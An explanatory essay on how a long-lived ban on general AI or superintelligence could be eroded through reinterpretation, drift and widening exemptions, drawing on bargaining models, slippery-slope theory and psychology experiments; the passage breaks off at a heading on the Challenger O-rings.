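# How a long-lived ban on general AI could be eroded by redefinitions and exemptions

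## What a ban on general AI would forbid, and what counts as erosion

A ban on general AI is a law or treaty that forbids anyone to build AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work about as well as people, or better. Supporters fear that developers would lose control of such systems or that someone would use them to cause a catastrophe. Many expect a ban to last for years, perhaps decades. Over that time it can erode, which means that it loses its effect through steps that are each accepted as lawful. Officials may come to interpret its wording more loosely, or the technology may become more capable without exceeding limits that once held it back.

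The word "general" refers to breadth. A single system that could draft a contract, repair a bank's software and plan a laboratory experiment, each as well as a trained professional, would be general AI. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks. No developer has shown one to the public, but an example would be a single system that outperformed the best chip designers, virologists and military planners at their own work.

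A permitted tool is an AI system that a ban leaves legal because its task, autonomy or capability is narrow. A program that only marks possible tumours on chest X-rays is a clear case. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that wants a halt, has drafted an international agreement. MIRI's *Summary* of it lists medical diagnosis, industrial automation and "scientific discovery" as permitted uses, and scientific discovery is a less clear case because it covers much more than reading X-rays.

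Drafters do not always distinguish general AI from superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's summary of their US bill, applies the word "superintelligence" to any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, which is general AI.

None of the proposals is law as of December 2026. Senator Sanders and Congressman Casar introduced their bill in September, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, judged it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a private member's bill drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. Such bills rarely become law, as Pinsent Masons notes in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the government to back the bill, but the government replied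 that a ban was not the right approach, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want the United States and China to lead the agreement, but concede that the political will does not yet exist.

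### Four places where a ban can give way

Any ban has to define what it forbids, which is unusually hard for AI because the danger lies in what a system can do, and developers often learn that only after they have built it. Definitions therefore rely on words of degree. The US bill would outlaw systems with the capacity to automate or "greatly accelerate" AI research, and Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article hostile to the bill, points out that people could argue over what counts as "greatly". A regulator who set a high threshold for "greatly" would narrow the ban without changing its text.

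Because the definition is so hard to apply, drafters add a measurable threshold to stand in for it. They usually set it in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than it took to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025. They would rather limit capability directly, but they use compute because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before training it. Since compute is only a proxy, the threshold can fail if officials raise it or change how they count compute, or if the same amount of compute comes to produce more capable models.

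Exemptions can also weaken a ban, though any workable ban needs them. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be too broad and that it should not cover spellcheckers. Their draft also lets officials authorise medical systems, self-driving vehicles, safety evaluations and other activities that they judge safe, in some cases above the prohibited level of compute. But an exemption usually depends on a system's stated purpose, which is a poor guide to what else the system can do.

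Finally, someone has to interpret the ban's terms and keep them up to date. In the MIRI draft, a technical body does this under a council on which the United States and China each hold a veto. In ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the campaign's draft of the British bill, the Home Secretary does much of this through regulations. Whoever has this role can change the definition, the threshold and the exemptions without amending the founding text. Drafters accept that risk because a ban that needed a new treaty for every technical correction would soon be out of date.

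### Erosion and the other ways a ban can fail

A ban can fail in more familiar ways. A government might train a forbidden system secretly in a hidden data centre, or do so openly and dare others to respond. It might withdraw, which under the MIRI draft requires giving twelve months' notice and surrendering or disabling its large chip clusters. A legislature might vote to repeal a national ban. Withdrawal and repeal both leave a dated public record. Existing or proposed defences include inspections and whistleblowers against secret cheating, and sanctions or, as a last resort, force against open breach.

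Erosion offers an inspector nothing to find. Inspectors could certify full compliance every year while the ban gradually stopped preventing anything.

Whether a step counts as erosion or breach depends on who accepts it. The MIRI draft forbids states from splitting up clusters of chips so that they no longer meet the definition of a cluster that needs monitoring. A state that did so would be in breach. If the technical body later ruled that clusters split in this way did not need monitoring, doing this would become lawful, and the ban would have eroded.

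Erosion takes three forms. The first is reinterpretation, in which the text stays the same but its accepted meaning changes. For example, a regulator might decide that ten successive training runs on one model count as ten separate runs, each under the compute limit, rather than one run far above it. The second is drift, in which the text and its interpretation stay the same but the world changes. Better training methods might let developers stay within the limit while building a system that would once have needed many times the permitted compute. The third and most visible is a widening exemption. An allowance for medical imaging might grow to cover drug discovery, and then any general research assistant that a hospital uses.

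Unlike the other forms of erosion, drift needs no decision. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. If that pace continued for five years, a run at the legal limit could do what had once taken about 240 times as much compute. Their draft would restrict research to slow this down, and it would let officials lower the threshold. But a lower threshold could last longer than thirty days only if both the United States and China agreed. The veto that guards against careless loosening would therefore also let either country block the correction of an outdated limit.

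### A test for erosion

Many changes to a ban would do no harm, and some would improve it. As a working test, a change counts as erosion, regardless of intent, if it lets people build more dangerous systems without meeting the ban's own conditions for lifting it. Drift counts as a change here, even though nobody chose it.

A measure of erosion has to start from the ban's original terms. Almost any step looks small compared with last year's rules, which is why salami tactics work. Someone using them divides a large gain into steps too small to provoke resistance.

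The test also needs conditions for lifting a ban, and proposals set different ones. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely, along with "strong public buy-in". Scher and colleagues suggest a longer list, including a field of alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend) with a record of success over years, strong controls on misuse, and a development project under global monitoring. The US bill would ban superintelligence permanently, so only open repeal could lift that ban. Its pause on other advanced AI would end once a new federal agency had set safety rules. An agency could meet that condition on paper with lax rules, and the test would then detect little erosion because it can be no stricter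 than the conditions the drafters wrote.

To see how the test works, suppose a treaty caps training at 10^24 FLOP and two applicants each want to use three times that amount.

A group of hospitals wants to train a model that reads scans. The technical body checks the code and confirms that the data contain only images and diagnoses. It allows one supervised run, then tests the model for abilities outside radiology and finds none. This is a legitimate adjustment because, although the hospitals went well over the cap, they did not build anything more dangerous than the treaty already allowed.

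The other applicant, which makes a general-purpose assistant, asks the technical body not to count the last stage of training toward the cap of 10^24 FLOP. In this stage, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The company argues that this merely refines a finished product, and the body agrees. The decision erodes the ban because the company can now train a system that is markedly better at writing software, breaking into computers and doing AI research, and nobody has shown that people can control such a system. On paper, this is still the more modest of the two requests, because the cap is unchanged and nobody has received an exemption.

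Real cases would be less clear. Both verdicts depend on how dangerous a system is judged to be, and the officials who judge this may be the same ones who approved the change. Because capability is hard to predict, they may also be unable to judge the danger until the training run is over.

### When loosening is right

There is a good case for relaxing a ban as knowledge grows, because a ban means giving up some benefits every year it lasts. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a Washington think tank, objected to the Sanders and Casar proposal on the grounds that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. ITIF opposes the ban outright rather than arguing for gradual relaxation, but an over-strict ban would forgo these same benefits.

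Supporters of a ban accept much of this. Scher and colleagues call the numbers in their draft best guesses that need further study, and they chose a low threshold because nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous capabilities. As that uncertainty shrinks, there is less reason to keep the threshold so low. Better monitoring could also justify looser limits. They expect that if chips could reliably report what they were doing, operators could use more of them for safe purposes, with fewer inspections. ControlAI's draft would oblige the Home Secretary to review the required precautions at least every six months and to give reasons for concluding that they restrict no more than the threat demands. A ban that could never be loosened would keep harmless tools from people who need them and would probably lose public support.

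None of this conflicts with the test, which allows any relaxation that adds no danger and any that meets the conditions for lifting the ban. Scher and colleagues foresee a harder case. Leaders might come to believe that a secret project elsewhere was about to build superintelligence, and might prefer to abandon the agreement and build it first, although none of the conditions had been met. They might be right, but withdrawal and repeal are available to them, as they are to anyone who shares ITIF's view that a ban is a mistake from the start. Both oblige a government to defend its choice in public, whereas a quiet change to the counting rules does not.

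### How long a ban could last

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are among the best-known advocates of a ban, but they do not expect one to be permanent. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that "some other off-ramp will be needed." They argue that research probably cannot be stopped completely, so with enough time somebody will find much more efficient ways to build AI, or a rogue actor will get around the ban. They also think a monitoring regime should not last forever. They guess that holding humanity at its present level of technology would take draconian control over what people think and do. Even without such control, they would consider it a poor choice, because they want humanity's descendants to be free to explore the stars and become what they wish. They want the ban to buy time, preferably to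 raise human intelligence through biotechnology until researchers are able enough to make the transition to superintelligence safely on the first attempt.

Although the ban has to end eventually, slow erosion matters if its purpose is to buy time, because erosion shortens the period in which the ban actually holds. Suppose that making superintelligence safe takes thirty years, but the ban stops restraining anyone after twelve. For the remaining eighteen years, the ban exists only on paper, and the people relying on it may not find out until late. After an open withdrawal, everyone would at least know that the time had run out.

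Yudkowsky and Soares also think that researchers who study existing models will understand them partially long before they understand them fully, and that partial understanding will be enough to build AI much more efficiently but not to make it safe. If so, the advances that cause drift will come before the knowledge that would justify lifting the ban.

A long-lived ban also gives officials many chances to loosen the rules. Over thirty years, the MIRI draft would lead to ten review conferences and at least four heads of the technical body, since none may serve more than eight years. ControlAI's draft would require about sixty reviews of the minister's precautions over the same period.

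## Why small steps go uncontested: models and arguments

Most of the changes from so many reviews would be minor, and a ban's defenders might reasonably let each one pass. The American economist Thomas Schelling gives the classic account of where that can lead in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence* (1966). He traces salami tactics back to childhood. A parent tells a child not to go in the water, so the child sits on the bank and dips his feet, which does not yet count as being "in". If the parent accepts this, he stands up, which makes him no wetter. Then he wades about and goes slightly deeper, arguing that it averages out because he goes back and forth. Soon the parent is calling to him not to swim out of sight.

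The child succeeds because the order was vague and enforcing it was a nuisance. Most commitments between states have the same weakness. No government starts a war because a few drunken soldiers have wandered across its border, so some trespass always goes unanswered, and usually nobody knows exactly how much. A challenger can test the limit by stopping a convoy or flying over a frontier. He calls it an accident if the other side objects, and otherwise does it again and treats the first time as a precedent. Where violations range continuously from trivial to grave, he can start with ones too small to bring a response and increase them "by imperceptible degrees".

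A developer could test an AI ban by leaving a short training run out of its annual report. If inspectors complained, the developer would blame a clerical error. If they did not, other developers might start leaving out short runs too, until the inspectorate changed its guidance to match common practice and the omissions became lawful.

Schelling also warns that salami tactics can fail. The Soviet Union gradually increased its presence in Cuba, apparently without realising that American patience had a limit. He suggests that a defender who cannot police every detail should become known for reacting unpredictably to small offences. A regulator could similarly pick minor requests at random and investigate them as thoroughly as major ones.

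### A worked example

Suppose a ban is worth 100 to its defender, and a challenger removes it in 20 slices worth 5 each. Contesting a slice uses up money, goodwill and political attention worth 12 to the defender. No slice is worth contesting by itself, since the defender would give up 12 to keep 5.

The answer changes if one fight would stop the whole series. Let p be the probability that yielding now leads to the loss of everything else. A fight then saves the 5 at stake today and another 95p on average. Fighting is worthwhile when 5 + 95p > 12, or when p is above about 0.07. Thinner slices raise this threshold slightly. With 100 slices worth 1 each, the condition becomes 1 + 99p > 12, so p must exceed about 0.11.

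Delay raises the bar much more, because there is less left to save. With slices of 5, it rises as follows.

| Value of the ban still intact | Probability of losing the rest above which a fight pays |
|---|---|
| 100 | 7% |
| 50 | 16% |
| 25 | 35% |
| 15 | 70% |
| 10 | A fight never pays |

Defenders might yield even though these bars are low at the start. One possible reason is that people underestimate p, and psychologists have run experiments on how people judge gradual change. Another is that the defender might lose the fight. If the chance of winning is only even, p has to exceed 0.2 rather than 0.07. A third is that whoever fights may bear the whole burden but get only part of the benefit. If ten governments share the benefit of the ban equally, each has a stake of 10, and none would give up 12 to save the ban, even if certain it would otherwise collapse.

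The outcome depends mostly on whether one fight also stops later slices. If it stops only one, fighting is never worthwhile, and defending all 20 would mean giving up 240 to protect something worth 100. The defender then loses the entire ban even though each decision not to fight was sound. Fighting one challenger can also use up the means to resist others. For this reason, Treisman (2004) argues that a state with limited resources and many potential challengers may deter the rest better by appeasing one. An agency with a dozen lawyers and a hundred applicants has the same problem.

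### Fearon's model of gradual concession

The arithmetic takes p as given. In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996), the political scientist James Fearon instead works out what a challenger will demand next. He studies prizes that make their holder stronger, such as territory, since a state that gives up land may face a more powerful neighbour later.

In his model, two states share a territory. In each period the challenger takes whatever share it likes, and the defender either accepts this or goes to war. The winner of a war keeps the whole territory permanently, and both sides suffer a fixed loss from the fighting. The more land the challenger held in the previous period, the more likely it is to win, so newly taken land adds to its strength only after a delay. Both sides know all of this, including the size of each other's loss. They value the future somewhat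 less than the present, and neither seeks risk.

If land can change hands in amounts of any size, and small transfers change the odds of victory only slightly, the model has a single equilibrium, in which no war occurs. The challenger always takes just enough to leave the defender indifferent between accepting and fighting.

In the simplest version, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the land. Each slice then has the size c(1 − δ)², where c is the damage a war would do to the defender and δ is the weight the defender gives to next year relative to this year. Suppose that the challenger starts with half the land, δ is 0.9, and c is 1, meaning that a war would do as much damage as losing one year's enjoyment of the entire territory. Each slice is then 1 per cent of the territory. If one year's enjoyment of the entire territory is worth 1, owning it for ever is worth 10. War gives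 the defender an even chance of that 10, which is worth 5, minus 1 for the damage, which leaves 4. If the defender yields, it enjoys 49 per cent of the land this year, worth 0.49, and can still fight next year at slightly worse odds, which is worth 3.51 today. That also comes to 4, so it yields. It faces much the same choice every year, and after fifty years it has no land left.

The defender has made no mistake. Keeping its half for ever would have been worth 5, and the slow loss leaves it 1 worse off than that, exactly as the war would have. Foresight helps it somewhat. If land had no effect on military strength, the challenger would take 10 per cent at once and then stop. Because the defender foresees that giving up land will weaken it, it refuses to concede that much at once, and the challenger has to take smaller pieces.

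The long-run outcome depends on how much each slice of land strengthens the side that takes it. If a small gain from an even split sharply shifts the odds of winning a fight, the side that starts ahead eventually absorbs most or all of the other. If it shifts them only a little, the defender loses land faster than it loses the ability to fight for the rest, and the concessions shrink until the two sides reach a stable division. For an AI ban, the comparable question is how much each relaxation strengthens the people who want the next one. A company allowed to sell a slightly better assistant gains revenue, customers and lobbyists. If those gains are large relative to the step, the model points towards the end of the ban, but if they are small, the ban might settle at a weaker but stable level.

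Gradual concession breaks down when every possible step has some minimum size, because a defender that cares enough about the future will not concede even one. The challenger then goes to war if it prefers fighting to the present division, and otherwise the status quo holds. Concession can also break down when a step would suddenly make the challenger more powerful. In Fearon's example, a river protects a capital. Both sides might prefer a small concession on the far bank to a war, but the challenger cannot credibly promise to stop once it is across. Powell (2006) finds the same basic mechanism behind preventive wars, in which a state attacks a rival before the rival grows stronger.

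An AI ban would involve steps of both kinds. A regulator could raise a compute limit by 1 per cent, but letting AI systems do AI research unsupervised would be closer to crossing the river, and defenders would have more reason to contest it. The model also simplifies a great deal, since a ban's defenders would be many governments, agencies and campaigners who valued each slice differently, and a real challenger would have to guess how much it could take.

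### How often states take land without asking

Daniel Altman, another political scientist, has counted how often states gain territory by coercion, in which a state threatens another until it hands land over, and how often by fait accompli, in which a state takes a limited piece of land and expects the loser to let it go. He compares the fait accompli to a robber grabbing a wallet instead of threatening to shoot. The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* reports from his article *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (2017) that states seized territory by fait accompli 112 times between 1918 and 2016, while public threats won territory only 13 times. From 1945 onwards, the figures were 82 and 2.

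Of the 112 seizures, 28 were immediate attempts by the loser to take the land back. That leaves 84 separate cases, a third of which met with a prompt response. Some challengers misjudged badly, as Argentina did when it took the Falkland Islands in 1982 and Britain went to war. Altman's later book, *Taking Territory*, covers 175 attempts at conquest up to 2024. According to a Dickey Center notice, *Dan Altman* (2026), the book shows that miscalculated seizures set off many of the wars since 1945.

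These counts are good evidence that challengers prefer to take small gains without asking, and that they often keep them. They are weaker evidence about salami tactics, which require a series of gains, because they don't show how often one seizure led to another. They also leave out states that considered a seizure and decided against it. And a land grab is an open breach, which gives opponents much more to point to than a revised counting rule in a technical annex would.

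### How one decision makes the next more likely

The models treat each side as a single decision-maker, but a ban depends on many voters, ministers and officials. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the American law professor Eugene Volokh (2003) asks how a first decision can change what such people do next. He defines a slippery slope as any case in which decision A, which someone may find appealing, makes others materially more likely to adopt B, which that person opposes. B does not have to follow logically from A. Volokh's examples concern guns, cameras, drugs and schools. The AI examples below are invented.

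Sometimes one step makes the next cheaper. Suppose 20 per cent of voters want no street cameras, 20 per cent want cameras without face recognition and 60 per cent want cameras with it, but three in ten of each group that wants cameras think the equipment costs too much. A proposal for cameras with face recognition fails with 42 per cent, while one for plain cameras passes with 56 per cent. Once the city has bought the cameras, cost is no longer an objection, and face recognition passes with 60 per cent. Nobody has changed their mind about it, and the voters who wanted only plain cameras have helped to bring about what they most opposed. Under an AI ban, member governments might pay for a guarded data centre so that hospitals could train medical models above the compute limit. Members that had refused to fund a centre for general AI research would then already own one that could be used for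 it.

Other slippery slopes arise because some people like a compromise less than either extreme. They may think it unfair. If a treaty let public hospitals train large models but not private drug companies, some members that had opposed any exemption might prefer a wide one to a discriminatory one. The compromise may also be tedious to administer. Officials who had to decide whether each project was truly "medical" might give up and exempt all of biology. Finally, people may dislike seeing a law flouted more than they dislike the law itself, which can lead to stricter rules. If developers openly ignored a limit on rented computing power, members that had never liked the limit might vote for tough inspections.

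A decision can also change people's underlying views, which stay the same in the cases above. Most people lack the time to study every question, so they take the law as evidence of what is right or safe. Volokh expects this to matter most when the subject is complex, the public trusts the institution, and people do not already feel strongly. If a regulator licensed an assistant to write software unsupervised for eight hours at a time, many people would assume that experts had found eight hours safe, and a proposal for twenty-four hours would seem less radical. People can also learn the wrong lesson from experience. If officials tripled a compute limit and two years passed without an accident, they might conclude that the higher limit was safe, even though no developer had yet used the extra compute.

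Small changes may also go unnoticed. Voters save their effort for large questions and defer to experts on the rest. Journalists cover the first step in a series but rarely the sixth or seventh. Politicians do not want to look petty or extreme. If a technical body relaxed its counting rules by 3 per cent every year, a minister who objected in the seventh year would have to explain why the previous six changes had been acceptable.

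Finally, a decision can shift political power. Volokh suggests that if registering a gun is enough of a burden, fewer people will own one, and fewer voters will then oppose confiscation. *Types of Political Power Slippery Slopes* also includes changes to voting rules, which alter who makes later decisions. An exemption from an AI ban would create firms, employees and customers with an interest in the next exemption. Even a victory with little practical effect can create momentum. If opponents of a ban won a minor vote, wavering ministers might decide that the ban was doomed and stop defending it. Volokh's remedy for momentum is to make the change part of a compromise that gives each side something, so that neither looks like the winner.

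### Drift, layering and conversion

Political scientists who study institutions have found that rules can lose their effect even when opponents cannot repeal them. James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen's *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010) distinguishes four kinds of change. Displacement replaces old rules with new ones, as repeal does. Layering adds new rules beside the old ones, which is how exemptions accumulate. The third kind is drift, and the fourth is conversion, in which people use an existing rule for a new purpose, usually by reinterpreting it.

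Jacob Hacker developed the idea of drift in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004), a study of American social policy. Opponents of the main social programmes mostly failed to abolish them, but Congress did not update the programmes as work and family life changed, so the programmes protected people against a shrinking share of the risks they faced. People who benefit from drift need only block updates, which is much easier than winning a vote for repeal and attracts less blame.

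Mahoney and Thelen also predict which kind of change is likely, based on how easily defenders can veto a change and how much discretion officials have in applying the rules. They expect layering where vetoes are strong and discretion is narrow, drift where vetoes are strong and discretion is wide, and conversion where vetoes are weak and discretion is wide. On this theory, the MIRI draft would be most exposed to layering and drift, because it gives the United States and China vetoes. ControlAI's bill leaves more to regulations made by one minister, so conversion would be the greater danger. Stronger vetoes would therefore change how a ban was likely to erode, but would not necessarily make it last longer.

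### Vague boundaries and conspicuous lines

Small steps are easiest to take when nobody can say which one matters. Philosophers call this the paradox of the heap, or sorites. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it from being a heap, yet someone who keeps removing grains will end up with no heap. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, an article on slippery slopes, notes that the philosopher Douglas Walton treats this as one of four types of slippery slope argument.

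Compute limits can be eroded in small steps because no single operation makes a training run dangerous. If 10^24 FLOP is acceptable, it is hard to argue that 1 per cent more is not. But 70 successive increases of 1 per cent double the limit, and 232 multiply it by ten.

One defence is to choose a line that everyone notices, even if its exact position is arbitrary. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. These answers were no better than many others, but they were focal points, meaning they stood out enough that each person could expect the other to choose them. A conspicuous limit could similarly help governments defend a ban together, since each would know which step the others were likely to resist.

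The blogger Scott Alexander applied this idea to gradual change in *Schelling Fences on Slippery Slopes* (2012). He imagines that someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1 per cent less reluctant to commit murder. The money seems like a good deal for such a small change. But the pill would also make him slightly more willing to take a second one, and a series of pills could turn him into a killer, which the original Gandhi would have done anything to prevent. His best protection is to choose a stopping point in advance and bind himself to it. Similarly, agency officials who have spent ten years approving exemptions may see less wrong with the next one than the people who wrote the rules would.

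A briefing on land grabs from NSI (2018) concludes that clearly declaring a line is "no panacea" and that tripwires are often the best deterrent. A tripwire is a small force that an attacker cannot avoid fighting, such as the Western garrison in Berlin during the Cold War, so that a minor seizure automatically becomes a major dispute. The nearest equivalent in a ban would be an automatic consequence, such as having any change to the counting rules expire after a year unless every member's legislature approved it. That would force a public argument over a change that would otherwise pass unnoticed.

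A fixed line resists erosion by small steps because people regard it as immovable, but a limit on AI training compute has to fall to keep up with better training methods. Each time officials lowered it, even for good reasons, they would show that it could move. A rule without a number, such as a complete ban on systems that conduct AI research, would avoid this problem, but people would then argue about which systems it covered.

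### Why many predicted slides never happen

Anyone who opposes a small change can predict disaster, and many such predictions turn out to be wrong. The usual objection to slippery slope arguments is that if people can stop now, they can also stop later. Volokh replies that different people may be deciding by then, or the same people may want different things. But he accepts that slippery slopes are unlikely when voters are well informed and like each option less the further it is from their favourite. Suppose 30 per cent of voters want no street cameras, 40 per cent want plain cameras and 30 per cent want cameras with face recognition. The middle group can vote with the face recognition group to get cameras, then with the group that wanted none to block face recognition.

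Volokh does not estimate how often slippery slopes occur. He offers examples and lists statistical, historical and psychological studies as future work. One example, in *Slippery Slope Arguments*, comes from Princeton, New Jersey. In 1993 a local health official who wanted to keep minors away from cigarette machines denied that there was a slippery slope towards a total ban on smoking in public places. The official's commission later banned smoking in all public accommodations, including restaurants and taverns. The example shows that such denials can be wrong, but people remember striking cases and forget the changes that led nowhere.

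The warnings could be useful even if few of them came true. In the worked example, if only one predicted slide in ten came true, a defender would be right to contest the first of 20 slices, provided that one fight settled the matter, but would be right to yield if there were 100.

*Salami Tactics* (2021), a study of expanding powers, finds that taking a little at a time is most attractive when retaliating would hurt the defender, gains are easy to seize and unlikely to be reversed, more gains are possible, and the challenger can calm fears about what it will take next. Several of these conditions would probably hold for an AI ban. Governments would hesitate to threaten a whole treaty over one exemption, there would always be a larger model to train, and each applicant could truthfully describe its request as modest. The steps would also have to add up to general AI. A hundred small extensions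 to one general assistant would be more likely to do that than a hundred exemptions for separate scan-reading programs.

Whether a step can be reversed matters most, because regulators can treat an easily undone step as an experiment and wait to see what happens. They can fairly easily withdraw permission to run a model in a monitored data centre, but not permission to publish its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, since anyone may have copied them. Reversal can be difficult even where it is technically possible. Schelling points out that "Stop where you are" is a simple demand, while "Go back" raises the question of how far. Members that wanted to restore an eroded ban would have to agree on which of many past changes to cancel, and some members would have built industries that depend on those changes.

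Resisting every small change also means losing useful ones. Volokh describes how people reject a measure they would otherwise support because they fear what might follow. He suggests that a firm outer limit can help by making the first step safer to accept. For example, a treaty might allow supervised training of large medical models but state in its founding text that nobody may use them for AI research. Members could then approve a cancer model with less fear of where it would lead, as long as the technical body had no power to decide what "AI research" meant.

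## How people judge gradual change: experiments and one disaster

The parent in Schelling's story sees every step the child takes into the water, but an overseer might not notice every small loosening of the rules. If each request differs only slightly from the last, officials could approve a series of changes they would have refused as a single request. Psychologists have tested this idea in the laboratory, and their results are weaker and more mixed than the popular image of a slowly boiled frog suggests.

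### The penny-jar experiments

In the most direct test, the business-school researchers Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman (2009, *When misconduct goes unnoticed*) showed 76 people, mostly students, pictures of a jar holding about $10 in pennies. Each picture came with an estimate, which participants could either reject or approve by signing a statement that they believed it was accurate to within 10 per cent. They earned 4 per cent of any estimate they approved, so high estimates paid better, but a computer checked one decision in ten and took $5 from anyone who had approved a bad estimate. Approving an estimate of $14 therefore earned 56 cents and cost an average of 50 cents in penalties. The researchers wanted to imitate an auditor who has a financial reason to please the client.

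For half the participants, the estimates stayed near $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the rest, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. Both groups then judged identical estimates for six rounds. People who had seen the gradual rise approved 52 per cent of these, while people who had seen the jump approved 24 per cent.

Three more experiments, with 74, 148 and 65 people, showed the same pattern. In one, participants ended by estimating the jar's contents themselves and earned money only if they were close. They guessed $11.14 on average after the gradual rise and $10.23 after the jump, so the gradual rise had apparently increased what they believed the jar held, though their average guess was still well below $14. In another, overseers earned a dollar for each correct verdict and nothing extra for leniency. With those incentives, approvals fell to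 19 per cent after the gradual rise and 3 per cent after the jump.

These findings are very weak evidence, although they would apply directly to an AI regulator if they held. Bazerman wrote in February 2025 that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, that it did not confirm the original results, and that he no longer stands by the paper's claims. He posted this on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators report what they know about the data in their joint papers. He also reported there that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four experiments and that he himself never had access to the raw data.

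Harvard separately concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct in four papers, which she denies. Those papers date from 2012, 2014, 2015 and 2020, so the penny-jar paper was not among them (Chavez and Devine Guzmán 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*). The university revoked her tenure in 2025. In November 2026 a federal judge dismissed all eight of her claims against Harvard but did not decide whether she had committed misconduct (Chavez 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial*). She has asked him to reconsider one of those claims.

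The paper is useful mainly as a clear statement of the hypothesis, because Bazerman has withdrawn his support for it and the data are unavailable to him. Still, a single failed replication does not prove that gradual change never makes an overseer less watchful.

### Whether small offences lead to larger ones

Another experiment studied people who break rules rather than those who enforce them. In *The Slippery Slope*, Welsh and colleagues (2015) gave participants chances to cheat. For one group, these chances started small and gradually grew. That group cheated at twice the rate of the others, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*. The researchers argue that people can easily justify a small indiscretion and that each justification makes the next one easier. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *The slippery slope is all downhill* reports that putting people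 in a vigilant frame of mind weakened the effect.

On this account, a developer that began by rounding down its reported compute might end up hiding whole training runs. But that would break the rules rather than erode them. The result also deserves only moderate confidence until others repeat it. When researchers tried to replicate findings from 164 social and behavioural science papers published between 2009 and 2018, they succeeded for only about half of the papers.

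*The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument* (2011), by Adam Corner, Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford, addresses the problem of reinterpretation more directly. They proposed that people find such arguments convincing because admitting a borderline case to a category moves the category's boundary closer to the next case. In their experiments, people found a slippery slope argument stronger when the first case resembled the feared one, and this went together with a greater readiness to put both in the same category. If officials accepted software that writes radiology reports as "medical imaging", for instance, software that recommends treatment would seem closer to fitting that category. But the experiments measured how people respond to arguments and examples, and did not follow a real series of decisions.

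### Watchdogs that grow stricter

There is better evidence that people widen a category as examples of it become rarer, which could work in the opposite direction. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. At first, half the dots came from the blue end. For some students that share then fell in stages to 6 per cent, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier rejected. Students who saw a constant mix did not change their answers.

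The effect persisted in groups of 37 to 91 students when researchers warned them that blue dots would become rarer, offered them money for consistency, or made blue dots rare suddenly. It also appeared when 48 students judged whether computer-generated faces were threatening. In the task closest to regulation, participants acted as members of a research ethics board and ruled on 240 proposed studies. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

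An AI regulator that behaved in the same way would become stricter as its ban succeeded. In the first year, officials might refuse several general-purpose assistants and show little concern about a program that plans chemistry experiments. Once companies stopped applying for general-purpose assistants, the chemistry program might be the most worrying application officials received.

That depends on the ban deterring ambitious requests. When Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common instead of rarer, students called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue. A regulator who received a growing number of dangerous proposals might similarly become more lenient about the doubtful ones, and companies could encourage this by submitting a few extreme applications alongside the ones they wanted approved.

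Feedback can change how people respond when something becomes rare. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, ran two online experiments with 60 and 48 people, having published their plans in advance. Without feedback, people widened their idea of blue as blue dots became rare, as in the original study. When the computer told them after each answer whether they were right, they narrowed it. Shapes ranging from rounded to bumpy gave similar results, except that people who had just done the task with feedback showed no widening once the feedback stopped. The narrowing fits older research on simulated baggage screening, in which people miss more guns and knives when these are rare. Lyu and colleagues suggest that when targets are rare, most of the mistakes people can see are false alarms, so people correct themselves by raising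 fewer alarms.

Officials would probably hear far more about excessive caution than about excessive leniency. A company that thought an official had wrongly refused its application would appeal, brief journalists or ring a minister, while a wrong approval might have no visible result for years. The experiments with feedback may therefore be a better guide to officials' behaviour than the ones without it.

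The widening is also not universal. Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, cite later studies that found it in judgements of women's body size but not men's. They also trained a small neural network on a similar sequence of examples, and it shifted in the opposite direction. When one category became rare, the network recognised only 61 per cent of its members but nearly all members of the common category. The network was far too simple to tell us much about modern AI systems, but an agency that used software to find rare dangerous applications would need to check for the same bias.

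### The Challenger O-rings

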